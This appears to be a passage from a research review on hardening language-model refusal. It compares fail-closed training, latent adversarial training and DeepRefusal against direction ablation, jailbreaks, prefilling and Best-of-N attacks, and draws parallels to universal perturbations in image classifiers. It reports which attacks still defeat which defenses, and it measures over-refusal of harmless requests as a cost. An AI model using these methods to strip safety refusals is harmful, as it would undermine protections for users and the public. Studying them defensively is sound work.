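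In both models, five of the ten directions made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests when added to them. Both had therefore learned several directions that could cause refusal, but only the jointly trained model could still refuse without them. This is strong evidence that training can meet step 3.

The model was trained to refuse without these ten directions, so it should pass this test if training worked at all. Refusal might still depend on an eleventh direction. Coalson and Hong checked this by computing two new directions from each finished model, one by difference in means and one by gradient search, and ablating each separately. The table gives the attack success rate for the difference-in-means direction first, then for the gradient-search direction.

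| Model | No defense | Targeted LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% / 63.5% | 7.0% / 3.0% | 1.0% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% / 93.0% | 51.5% / 23.5% | 16.0% / 37.5% | 0.0% / 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% / 93.0% | 56.5% / 37.0% | 0.0% / 22.0% | 0.0% / 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% / 44.0% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 9.0% / 6.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

In the fail-closed Llama 3, ablating one newly found direction weakened refusal far more than ablating the ten old ones together (17% against 1%). Part of the model's refusal had apparently re-formed somewhere training hadn't reached. This hardly happened in the other three fail-closed models, but Coalson and Hong did not search any finished model for several new directions to ablate together.

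The effect of targeted LAT varied most. Gemma 2 9B hardly depended on either new direction, while Gemma 2 2B lost its refusals on more than half of the requests. Yet the study's six jailbreak attacks succeeded on average only 3.3% of the time against the LAT version of Gemma 2 2B and 2.0% against that of Llama 3. A model can therefore resist known jailbreaks while a single direction still controls much of its refusal. LAT may have protected these two models mainly by making the direction harder for a prompt to suppress. That would help against attackers who can only send prompts, but it wouldn't provide the new means of refusing that step 3 requires.

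A prompt can still exploit a direction that training has left in place. Coalson and Hong trained Gemma 2 9B to recover from harmful openings, without perturbing its activations during training. The word-scrambling FlipAttack succeeded 82% of the time both before and after. In the trained model, the attack suppressed the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. Yu and colleagues' restoration experiment lacked this random-vector control. The result supports step 2 for one more attack.

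### How attacks affect the retrained model

If a fail-closed model has several working refusal signals, a jailbreak has to weaken all of them. Coalson and Hong measured how much attacks weakened these signals in Llama 3. On plain harmful requests, the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with each of the first five refusal directions, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless requests. GCG suffixes lowered all five similarities by only 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR lowered the first two by 53% to 58%, to about the level of harmless requests, but the other three by only 25% to 45%.

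The researchers conclude that some directions always stay active enough to cause refusal. That is true of the attacks they measured, but nearly all of those attacks failed. Against this model, GCG succeeded 1% of the time, AutoDAN 0% and PAIR 1.5%. The measurements therefore show how unsuccessful prompts affect the directions, and none of the attacks was designed to suppress several directions at once. All five directions also weakened to some extent under each of the three attacks, so they do not block attacks fully independently.

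The last five directions had cosines near zero on all prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds taught the model to refuse in nonlinear ways that their search can't detect. Alternatively, the later searches may mostly have found the earlier directions again. The search rejected a candidate only if it lay almost exactly within the space spanned by the previous directions, and the researchers removed any overlap before measuring the cosines, so a near-repeat would have had little left to measure. Ten rounds of training may have produced only about five usable directions.

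### Results against jailbreaks

The results are much closer on the benchmarks than in the ablation test, where they were 1% and 97%. Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6% for fail-closed training and 2.1% for targeted LAT. The difference was just short of statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). Fail-closed training did significantly better than DeepRefusal (3.3%) and continuous adversarial training (4.5%).

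Fail-closed training and LAT work better against different attacks, which isn't visible in their overall averages. PAIR succeeded 2.3% of the time on average against the fail-closed models and 9.3% against the LAT models. FlipAttack succeeded 5.0% of the time against the fail-closed models and 0.2% against the LAT models. The 5.0% average is mostly due to the fail-closed Gemma 2 9B, where FlipAttack still worked on 21.5% of requests. More redundancy evidently doesn't help equally against every attack.

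Fail-closed training has a clearer advantage in avoiding over-refusal. Its models answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 77.6% for LAT. On the 50 harder questions, which sound dangerous but are harmless, the averages were 79.6% and 61.2%. Coalson and Hong had included 200 other questions of this kind in their training data, which probably helped. On IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, a more recent model, DeepRefusal had a lower attack success rate than fail-closed training (0.7% against 1.9%), but it answered only 38% of the dangerous-sounding questions, while the fail-closed version answered all of them.

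The advantage of removing directions jointly rather than one at a time also looks smaller on jailbreaks. Coalson and Hong report that joint removal lowered the success rate of four attacks on Gemma 2 2B to about a fifth of the rate after one-at-a-time removal. But those attacks had succeeded 54.8% of the time before training and about 1% after joint removal, so one-at-a-time removal probably lowered the rate to near 6%. Most of the gain against these attacks therefore did not require redundancy. A developer who looked only at jailbreak success rates could easily miss that a model still depended on a handful of directions.

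GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR were at least searching against each defended model, but with their default settings and their usual goals. In further tests, Coalson and Hong gave the attacker more attempts or more control. Best-of-N jailbreaking makes random changes to a request, such as shuffling or capitalizing letters, and keeps trying until one version works. After 7,200 attempts per request, it succeeded on these shares of requests:

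| Model | No defense | Targeted LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 82% | 10% | 8% | 12% |

Even random variation, with no knowledge of the defense, succeeds far more often than you would expect from the single-digit averages. Fail-closed training did best on one model and worst on the other.

Fail-closed training was weaker against attacks that prefill the model's reply. It cut their average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7% over five models, and to 5.5% or less in three of them. But they still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time against Llama 3, which had kept refusing without any of its ten directions. Multiple refusal signals in the prompt help little if the model stops acting on them once its reply has begun. Training on harmful openings, as in DeepRefusal, may still be necessary for such models.

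For developers who train against a single direction, the main lesson is to attack the finished model using directions computed from that model by more than one method, and to remove several together. Ablating only the original direction would have made DeepRefusal look perfect on Llama 2. For attackers who can only send prompts, the most important experiment missing from these studies is a search for a prompt that suppresses all of a retrained model's refusal directions at once. Wollschläger and colleagues did this for one direction in an ordinary model. Coalson and Hong left out reasoning models, which they think may refuse in nonlinear ways that this kind of training can't target.

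## Universal perturbations in image classifiers

Image classifiers offer the closest historical parallel to a shared jailbreak mechanism. In 2017, researchers showed that a single faint pattern could make a classifier mislabel most of the images they added it to. Several teams then tried to remove this weakness by retraining, and most tested the retrained classifier by searching for a new pattern that fooled it. Their results are relevant to steps 1, 3 and 4 of the durability argument, but only by analogy.

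### One pattern for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, studied six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They looked for one perturbation δ, the same for every image x, that met two conditions:

label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) for most images x

no entry of δ is larger than ε in size

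Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the group set ε to 10, so people can hardly see the change. Their algorithm works through 10,000 training images. Whenever the current δ does not change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to δ, and trims the result to stay within ε.

The group then added the finished perturbations to 50,000 new images. The fooling rate, the share of images whose label changed, ranged from 77.8% for the VGG-19 network to 93.7% for VGG-F. The perturbations also worked on networks they weren't made for, with fooling rates between 39% and 74%. A perturbation made from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still fooled one network on more than 30% of new images.

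Later search methods showed that these rates were only a minimum. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists attacks that raised the fooling rate for VGG-16 from 78.3% to 97.4%. One attack reached 89.5% without using any of the network's training images.

### A shared subspace

Moosavi-Dezfooli's group examined the decision boundary, the surface in pixel space where the classifier's label changes, to explain why one perturbation works on so many images. The shortest path from an image to this surface runs along the normal, the direction at right angles to the surface. If the normals for different images pointed in unrelated directions, no small perturbation could push many images across the boundary at once.

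The group computed normals for many images in the CaffeNet network, scaled each to length 1, and applied singular value decomposition. The singular values fell much faster than they would for random directions, so most normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images.

A random vector from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used to find the subspace. A random vector of the same length from the whole pixel space fooled it on only 10%, while an optimized universal perturbation of that length fooled it on about 85%. Both the subspace and the choice of direction within it therefore affect how often a perturbation fools the network.

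Perturbations can share a subspace without sharing a single direction. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm on the same images in different orders, they got five nearly orthogonal perturbations for one network, with no two having a cosine similarity above 0.1. The perturbations may still be somewhat related, because they looked alike and 0.1 is well above what chance would produce in about 150,000 dimensions.

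Very different perturbations can exploit the same weakness. Suppose images have three pixels, and the normals for two images are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). A perturbation changes an image's label if its dot product with that image's normal is more than 2. The perturbation (5, 0, 0) has dot products of 4 and 3, so it works on both images. The perpendicular perturbation (0, 5, 0) has dot products of 3 and 4, so it works on both too. If the developer trained the classifier to ignore the first pixel, the first perturbation would fail, but the second would work as well as before.

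The perpendicular refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found may give an attacker the same kind of alternative.

### Retraining on fixed perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli's group also tried to defend a network by training it on perturbed images. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each training image half of the time. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

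They then repeated the cycle with ten new perturbations made for the retrained network. The fooling rate went back up to 80.0%, and further repetitions never brought it below 76.2%. They did not report how well the old perturbations worked on the retrained network. The defense might have looked much better if they had tested only those.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network adapts to the particular perturbations in its training data because they stay fixed while the network changes. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern after DeepRefusal training, which also uses a fixed target. It became partly dependent on a new direction.

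### Updating the perturbation during training

Later methods compute new perturbations throughout training. They differ in how often they do this and whether they keep the old ones.

In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) base their training method on fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves. They train the classifier for several thousand steps, compute a universal perturbation for it, add this perturbation to all the earlier ones, and continue training on the whole collection. They always test with the newest perturbation, before the classifier has trained on it.

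Pérolat's group limited perturbations to 16 pixel levels for CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten classes), 8 for CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and 24 for ImageNet. Fictitious play made the classifiers more robust than ordinary training did on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack almost matched accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training, which computes a separate perturbation for each image, gave no protection, and the group attributed this to the unusually high limit.

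Mummadi et al. instead compute new perturbations for every batch of training images. They divide the batch into small groups and find one perturbation for each group, so that it has to work on several images at once. They call this shared adversarial training. With groups of one image, it is standard adversarial training.

Robustness here is the size of the smallest universal perturbation that makes the network misclassify 75% of images. For a CIFAR-10 network without defenses, this was 14.9 pixel levels. Shared training with groups of 64 images raised it to 22.7 without reducing accuracy on clean images, and to 44.1 when accuracy was allowed to drop from 93% to 90%. On 200 classes of ImageNet, robustness rose from 8.4 to 25.6 levels, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. After shared training, an attacker needs perturbations large enough to be plainly visible.

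Mummadi and colleagues also tested the two earlier defenses on CIFAR-10, and both fictitious play and retraining on fixed perturbations did worse than standard adversarial training. At the same clean accuracy, standard adversarial training was only about 5 levels behind shared training. Pérolat and colleagues, by contrast, found that standard adversarial training failed. The ranking may depend on the setup, because Mummadi's group didn't reproduce the fictitious-play experiment exactly and the two teams used different networks and training limits.

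In *Universal Adversarial Training* (2020), Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues found a method that takes much less computation, only twice as much as ordinary training. They keep a single perturbation throughout training and update it by one gradient step per batch, right after updating the network. They measure accuracy under attack instead of the fooling rate, because the fooling rate also counts images whose label changes from wrong to right.

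Their method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 9.2% to 91.8% under a universal attack of up to 8 pixel levels, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2% to 93.5%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 10 pixel levels, accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0% in AlexNet, an older network, and from 7.2% to 74.4% in the larger ResNet-101. The group computed new perturbations for the trained networks, so the gains are not limited to old attacks.

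Training against a single perturbation may still be too narrow. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* that one universal perturbation harmed some classes far more than others, and left a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on birds intact. They therefore trained with a separate perturbation for each class. The table shows their results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, with their own version of Shafahi's method in the third row.

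| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 20.2% |
| Standard adversarial | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| Universal adversarial | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| Class-wise universal | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The last network is almost immune to the universal perturbations that Benz and colleagues could find within the limit of 8 levels. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100, where class-wise training raised accuracy under attack from 71.8% to 74.0%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar benefit from varied disturbances in language models.

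These successes are evidence that a shared weakness does not always come back. They suggest that the 2017 retraining failed largely because of how it was done. Like the later methods, Targeted LAT and ReFAT update the disturbance during training.

### Perturbations made for one image

An attacker who knows the image in advance can make a perturbation just for that image. To see how this differs from a universal attack, compare the loss that each attacker can cause:

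Universal attack: max over δ of E [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Image-specific attack: E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker chooses one δ for all images in the first line and a separate δ for each image in the second. Suppose there are two images, and one perturbation causes losses of 5 and 0 on them while another causes losses of 0 and 5. A universal attacker gets an average loss of 2.5 with either perturbation. An image-specific attacker uses the better perturbation for each image and gets an average loss of 5.

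The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because an image-specific attacker can use the same δ for every image. So a classifier that resists image-specific perturbations of a given size also resists universal ones of that size, but the reverse doesn't follow.

Mummadi's group measured the difference on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel as road, pedestrian and so on. The attacker tried to make the network output the labels of a completely different scene. The table shows the smallest successful perturbation the group found, in pixel levels, so higher numbers are safer. For image-specific perturbations, the group reports the undefended network's figure only as about a quarter of the figure for standard adversarial training.

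| Training | Universal perturbation | Image-specific perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | about 3 |
| Standard adversarial | 62.5 | 11 |
| Shared adversarial | 111.7 | 5.9 |

Shared training was much better than standard training against universal perturbations, but only about half as good against image-specific ones. It still roughly doubled the network's original resistance to image-specific attacks, so some of the protection carried over. But a perturbation tailored to a known image needed to be only about one-nineteenth as large as a universal one to fool the network.

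The researchers attribute the difference to what each attacker can change in the picture. An image-specific perturbation can add features of the target scene and erase features of the original, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can't erase edges, because the attacker doesn't know where they will be. Training against universal perturbations therefore teaches the network to ignore added features but does little to protect the original ones.

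Shafahi and colleagues describe an even larger gap on ImageNet. Their hardened ResNet-101 kept 74.4% accuracy under universal perturbations of up to 10 levels. But they report that no ImageNet model of the time could resist image-specific perturbations within the same limit, which suggests that theirs would also have failed against an attacker who tailored a perturbation to each image.

### A defense based on hidden layers

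Democratic Training, a more recent defense, is closer to latent adversarial training because it starts from a pattern in the network's activations. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found that universal perturbations aimed at a chosen label lower the entropy of the later layers. Entropy is low when a few units account for most of a layer's activity. The researchers interpret the drop as a few features from the perturbation overwhelming those from the image.

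The method therefore alters clean images to lower this entropy, and fine-tunes the network to label the altered images correctly. It doesn't need examples of universal perturbations, and it uses at most 5% of the original training data. Across seven networks, it reduced the success rate of existing targeted perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points.

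The group then used the same attack algorithm to compute new perturbations for six of the repaired networks. These succeeded 23.6% of the time on average and 40.9% in the worst case. The defense still helped a great deal, but a static evaluation made it look about eight times better than it was.

Sun and colleagues also designed an attack that tries to keep the entropy normal, and report that it succeeded less than 1% of the time against one repaired network. This does not seem to be strong evidence of robustness to an adaptive attacker, because the group probably made those perturbations for the original network and so never tried the entropy-aware attack directly on the repaired one. With the entropy term switched off, the attack is the same as the ordinary one, yet it succeeded only 0.1% of the time in this experiment, compared with 11.5% when the group recomputed the ordinary attack for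 the repaired network.

The defense was also weaker against perturbations that aim for any wrong label instead of a chosen one, reducing their success rate from 90.7% to 30.0%. In the network where the group examined these perturbations, the entropy didn't clearly distinguish altered images from clean ones. A missing internal signal may also be why most latent training methods did little against CodeChameleon in language models.

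Sun's group compared their method with several older defenses against universal perturbations. Targeted attacks succeeded 56% and 62% of the time against two defenses that limit unusually large activations. A third defense, which adds layers to rebuild vulnerable features, reduced the rate to 1.1%, but it requires a developer to change the network and compute many perturbations in advance. A strong form of standard adversarial training reduced the rate to 2.2% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 11 percentage points.

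The success of adversarial training also depends on the form of the attack. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021), standard and universal adversarial training both helped against faint perturbations spread over the whole image. Neither method helped when the researchers used it to train against universal patches, which cover a small area but can change it completely. Pérolat's group, however, used fictitious play to improve robustness to patches.

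Researchers are still developing both attacks and defenses. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a new category-based training method, created partly because training on ordinary universal perturbations can cause additional errors. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) proposes an evolutionary search for stronger perturbations. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), nobody had previously tested universal attacks on driving systems built on models that process both images and text.

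### How far the parallel with refusal goes

In both image classifiers and chat models, very different inputs share a weakness that spans several directions. The defenses are also similar. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed training removes every refusal direction found so far, much as fictitious play keeps every past perturbation. Keeping the old directions was essential in their ablation test, but the evidence from images is less clear, because shared and universal adversarial training work well without storing old perturbations.

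A shared direction is less surprising in a chat model, however. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group point out that a linear classifier with only two classes has a flat boundary, so all the boundary's normals lie along one line. Refusing or complying is roughly a two-class choice, whereas an ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes. We should therefore expect some common direction even in a well-defended chat model. Security depends on how hard it is for an attacker to push the model far enough along that direction, or to find a way around it.

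An attacker adds a perturbation δ directly to an image classifier's input pixels, and the defender trains against δ in the same space. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs a model's activations, which an attacker can influence only through a prompt, so the changes it trains against may not match those a prompt can cause.

The best results for images also hold only when the change to each pixel stays within a fixed limit, such as 8 levels. This limit makes sense because a larger change would be visible. A jailbreak has no comparable limit, since the attacker can rewrite the whole prompt as long as the answer is still useful. The patch experiments show that even in images, a training method that protects against one kind of change may not protect against another.

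Most importantly, a universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker has never seen, while someone writing a jailbreak knows the request and can tailor the prompt to it. Human templates and reusable suffixes are like universal perturbations. PAIR tailors its wording to each request, so it is more like an image-specific attack, even if its prompts all suppress the same direction. The success of universal adversarial training is therefore encouraging for defenses against reusable jailbreaks, but the Cityscapes results suggest that such training would protect much less against tailored ones.

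## Mathematical analysis of shared directions

The researchers who discovered universal perturbations in image classifiers also proved conditions under which a classifier must have one. Their theorems connect a shared weakness to the shape of the boundary between a model's possible decisions, which helps show what step 4 of the durability argument requires.

### Flat boundaries

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) defines r(x) as the smallest change that brings an image x to the decision boundary. This change is perpendicular to the boundary near x. To keep the formulas simple, the paper assumes r(x) has length 1 for every image.

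In one theorem, they treat the boundary near each image as flat. Suppose the normals for nearly all images lie close to a subspace with m dimensions, so that the part of r(x) inside it always has length at least 1 − ξ. Then there is a single vector v such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images, and

length of v ≤ √(2.72 m) / (δ(1 − ξ))

In the proof, v is chosen at random from the subspace. A random vector of length ρ usually has a component of about ρ/√m along any given normal in the subspace, so a length of a few times √m moves most images across the boundary. If random vectors work on a fraction 1 − δ of images on average, at least one of them must work on at least that fraction. Random noise from the whole pixel space would need a length that grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, and that number is usually far larger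 than m.

The bound is loose. For δ = 0.2 the formula gives a length of 8.2, but a vector of length 1 is enough if all the normals lie along one line. The theorem also allows v to work in either direction, because adding v to images on both sides of a flat boundary moves only half of them across it. Someone attacking a chat model doesn't have this problem, since harmful requests start on the refusal side. If refusal depended on one linear threshold, a single shift would turn it off for all of those requests.

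Deep image classifiers don't fit this theorem well. Their normals spread over more dimensions than there are classes, so the formula allows perturbations much larger than those that work in practice.

### Curved boundaries

The researchers attribute this to the boundary curving toward the images. Suppose a harmful request is 1 unit from the edge of the region where a model refuses. If the edge is flat, moving the request at right angles to the shortest path to the edge never takes it out of the region. If the edge is a circle of radius 5, the request is 4 units from the center, and the same sideways move takes it out after √(5² − 4²) = 3 units.

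The curved-boundary theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary curves toward nearly every image by at least κ, where a larger κ means a sharper curve. A share β of the directions in the subspace may be exceptions. Then one vector v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images, and

length of v ≤ √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

With m = 10 and δ = 0.1, this limit falls from 10.9 to 3.0 as κ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The assumptions don't involve the normals, so the shared weakness would exist even if the normals pointed in unrelated directions. This limit falls with more dimensions of shared curvature, whereas the flat-boundary limit rises when the normals spread over more dimensions.

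To test the theorem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the curved directions of a small network from 100 images. Random vectors from that subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, much more often than vectors from the subspace of normals.

Removing a linear direction may therefore not remove the weakness. Training that pushes the boundary back along the shortest path doesn't necessarily push it back in other directions. The group also attribute the poor results of their own retraining to the curved directions that remained. They recommend suppressing the whole subspace but leave the method to future work.

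Curvature is only one possible explanation, however. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) argues that curvature toward an image limits how far away the decision boundary can be in that direction, and that universal perturbations follow if the same directions are curved for most images. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that how easily a classifier is fooled depends on the distance to the boundary, whatever its shape.

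In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) found universal perturbations without using curvature. They approximated a hidden layer's response to a small change v by a matrix product, J(x)v, and searched for the v that disturbed the layer most across 64 images. Their best perturbations for three networks had fooling rates between 44% and 60%. Much of the shared weakness may therefore come from early layers that amplify the same changes in every image.

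The refusal studies in the earlier sections did not measure the curvature of the boundary between refusing and complying. Kirch and colleagues found that probes with curved boundaries changed compliance more than linear probes did, which is weak evidence that the boundary between refusing and complying is also curved.

### The cost of silencing several refusal signals

Suppose that training works as the durability argument hopes, and the model ends up with several ways to refuse. The following model is an illustration, not a description of a real network. Refusal fires if any of k perpendicular components of the activation is above zero, and a harmful request puts each of them at height a. Silencing one component takes a shift of length a. Silencing all of them takes

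√(a² + a² + … + a²) = a√k

Ten components therefore multiply the required shift by only 3.2, and a hundred multiply it by 10. As in the flat-boundary theorem, the square root appears because one diagonal move makes progress along many perpendicular directions at once.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If every pair of directions has cosine c, the required shift is a√(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)). Joad and colleagues found cosines of about 0.5 between refusal directions for different kinds of request, though these were not independent ways of refusing.

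| Ten refusal signals | Shift that silences all of them |
|---|---|
| Perpendicular, each at height a | 3.2a |
| Cosine of 0.5 between each pair, each at height a | 1.3a |
| Perpendicular, but training only divided the original signal among them | a |
| Prompts cannot lower all of them together | No prompt is enough |

The last row is the defender's best case. Wording that weakens one signal might strengthen another, and then no prompt could suppress them all. But if all ten signals depend on a single earlier classification of the request as harmful, a prompt that changes this classification suppresses all ten. In Coalson and Hong's model trained without ten directions, jailbreaks weakened the first five signals together but unevenly, a result between these two cases.

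The length of a shift also doesn't measure how hard it is to find a prompt that causes it. Suppose each random rewording has a one-in-three chance of suppressing any given signal, independently of the others. An attacker would need about 3 attempts to suppress one signal but 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to suppress all ten at once. An attacker who can measure partial progress doesn't have to suppress all ten at once, so the number of attempts needed depends heavily on what the attacker can observe.

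Extra signals can also cause over-refusal. If any of ten independent signals can trigger a refusal, and each wrongly fires on 1% of harmless requests, the model refuses 9.6% of them. Labunets found that more varied refusals help against ablation of a single direction, but considers them unlikely to be a complete defense.

The mathematical model leaves out differences between layers and tokens, signals that combine in nonlinear ways, and the attacker's need for a useful answer. But it shows that step 4 doesn't follow from the first three steps, because a language model can learn new ways to refuse and still be only slightly harder to attack.

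### The coverage problem

Latent adversarial training protects a model against a set of activation changes that the developer has chosen, such as all changes up to a certain size or all changes along one direction. An attacker can produce a different set. If f(x) is the activation for request x, the two sets are

trained against: every δ with length at most ε, or every multiple of r

available to an attacker: f(x′) − f(x), for every token sequence x′ that still conveys the request

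The mismatch is clearest for suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker append any tokens to a prompt, but they train against small changes to the embeddings of existing tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. None of them is among the changes used in training, because they all make the prompt longer, so any protection against them has to come from generalization.

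The sets can also differ when the length of the prompt doesn't matter. In a two-dimensional example, a harmful request has the activation (10, 0), and refusal lies along the first axis. One developer trains against every change to the activation of length 4 or less, and another trains against every change along the first axis.

| What the shifted activation is | Shift | Within length 4? | Along the first axis? |
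|---|---|---|---|
| A mild jailbreak | (−3, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| A jailbreak that strongly suppresses refusal | (−9, 0) | No | Yes |
| A jailbreak that also moves sideways | (−4, 6) | No | No |
| A harmless request that sounds dangerous | (−3, 1) | Yes | No |
| A state that no prompt produces | (0, −3) | Yes | No |

Neither developer's training covers the sideways jailbreak. The first developer also trains the model to refuse in a region that contains a harmless request, so the model will over-refuse unless other training data corrects this.

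Hu and colleagues measured such a gap in Llama 3 8B. They tested both standard attacks and prompts that their language model generated by working backward from harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates, followed by the share of XSTest's harmless questions that each model answered.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Generated prompts | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 66.0% |
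| Targeted LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 53.6% |
| Both (distributional training) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 46.4% |

Targeted LAT stopped most of the optimized attacks but hardly any of the generated prompts. Training on generated prompts alone had nearly the opposite effect. The result for continuous adversarial training is striking because Hu's group limited the number of search steps but not the size of the perturbations. Training could in principle include any change to the embeddings, but the model only encountered those that a short search found.

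The group also prove a bound for their own method:

|risk on real prompts − risk on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mτ

Here M is the largest possible loss, and τ measures how much the generated prompts differ from real prompts that lead to harmful answers, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). If the loss runs from 0 to 1, the bound is uninformative once τ reaches 0.5. The distribution of the real prompts is also unknown. Finally, the bound applies to average risk, but an attacker can choose a rare prompt.

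### Activations that no prompt produces

The developer's set can also be too large. *MixAT* (2025) notes that perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to any tokens. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for activations deeper in the model. Adding a difference-in-means vector to one prompt's activations almost surely produces activations that no other prompt can produce.

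There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a fixed vector to one prompt's activations would match another prompt's only if it landed exactly on another of these points. In a network built from smooth functions and started from random weights, the probability of this is zero, and ordinary training doesn't change that. Even if someone chooses a vector that forces a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

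An attacker may not need an exact match, though, because a prompt that brings the activations close to the steered state might have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. In tests on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the prompt whose activations came closest to the steered ones was usually the original prompt, which the model still refused. The search covered only prompts of the same length as the original.

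They also tested Llama 3 8B with and without LAT. With LAT, the success rate of a simple prefilling attack fell from 93% to 0%, but that of activation steering fell only from 99% to 91%. These rates come from searching the replies for standard refusal phrases, so they may count some harmless replies as successes. Even so, the gap between the two attacks on the LAT version is large, as was the gap between jailbreaks and ablation in two of Coalson and Hong's LAT models.

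Training against unreachable states may be wasted effort, or it may help the model generalize, as Casper and colleagues hope. The model's answer rate on XSTest fell from 66% to 44% after LAT. This is consistent with training against unreachable states causing over-refusal, but the same training also exposed the model to many more refusals, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### A theory of training in embedding space

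*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first mathematical account of why training on perturbed embeddings should help against real prompts, even if those embeddings don't correspond to any real prompt.

The analysis uses a linear transformer, which has a single attention layer and lacks the nonlinear steps of a standard transformer. Its prompt contains N worked examples, each a list of numbers x with the answer y = w · x, followed by a new x without an answer. The hidden weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples. This task is called in-context linear regression.

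In training, an adversary moves the embedding of each example by at most ε. In testing, an attacker instead changes the last M examples themselves, before the model embeds them, by at most ρ each. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

Here σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The O notation omits constant factors. A larger ε lowers the first term, so perturbing embeddings in training can protect against changes to the input.

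The protection comes from making the model less sensitive to its examples. If the embedding matrix stays fixed and ε becomes very large, the model's prediction shrinks to zero for every question. No attack can then change the prediction, but it is useless, just as a chatbot would be if it refused every request. The resulting error is part of the O(1) term, which doesn't shrink.

The bound also falls as ε grows only if the embedding matrix's singular values stay about the same, but training changes that matrix too. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, doubling every entry of the matrix has the same effect on predictions as halving ε. Training can therefore cancel some of the perturbation by enlarging the embeddings.

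The proof needs further simplifications. Fu and Wang couldn't solve the original training problem exactly, so they analyzed one with a larger but simpler loss. They also assume a particular starting point for the weights and an embedding with no more dimensions than the input.

They argue that the setting still resembles a chat model, because linear attention behaves like real attention in some respects and a chat model also embeds its tokens by matrix multiplication. But the theory has no harmful requests, refusals or hidden layers to perturb. It applies most directly to continuous adversarial training, and only loosely to methods such as ReFAT that act on a refusal direction deep in the network. The attacks it covers also change a few numbers slightly, which is very different from a jailbreak that rewrites a request as a story.

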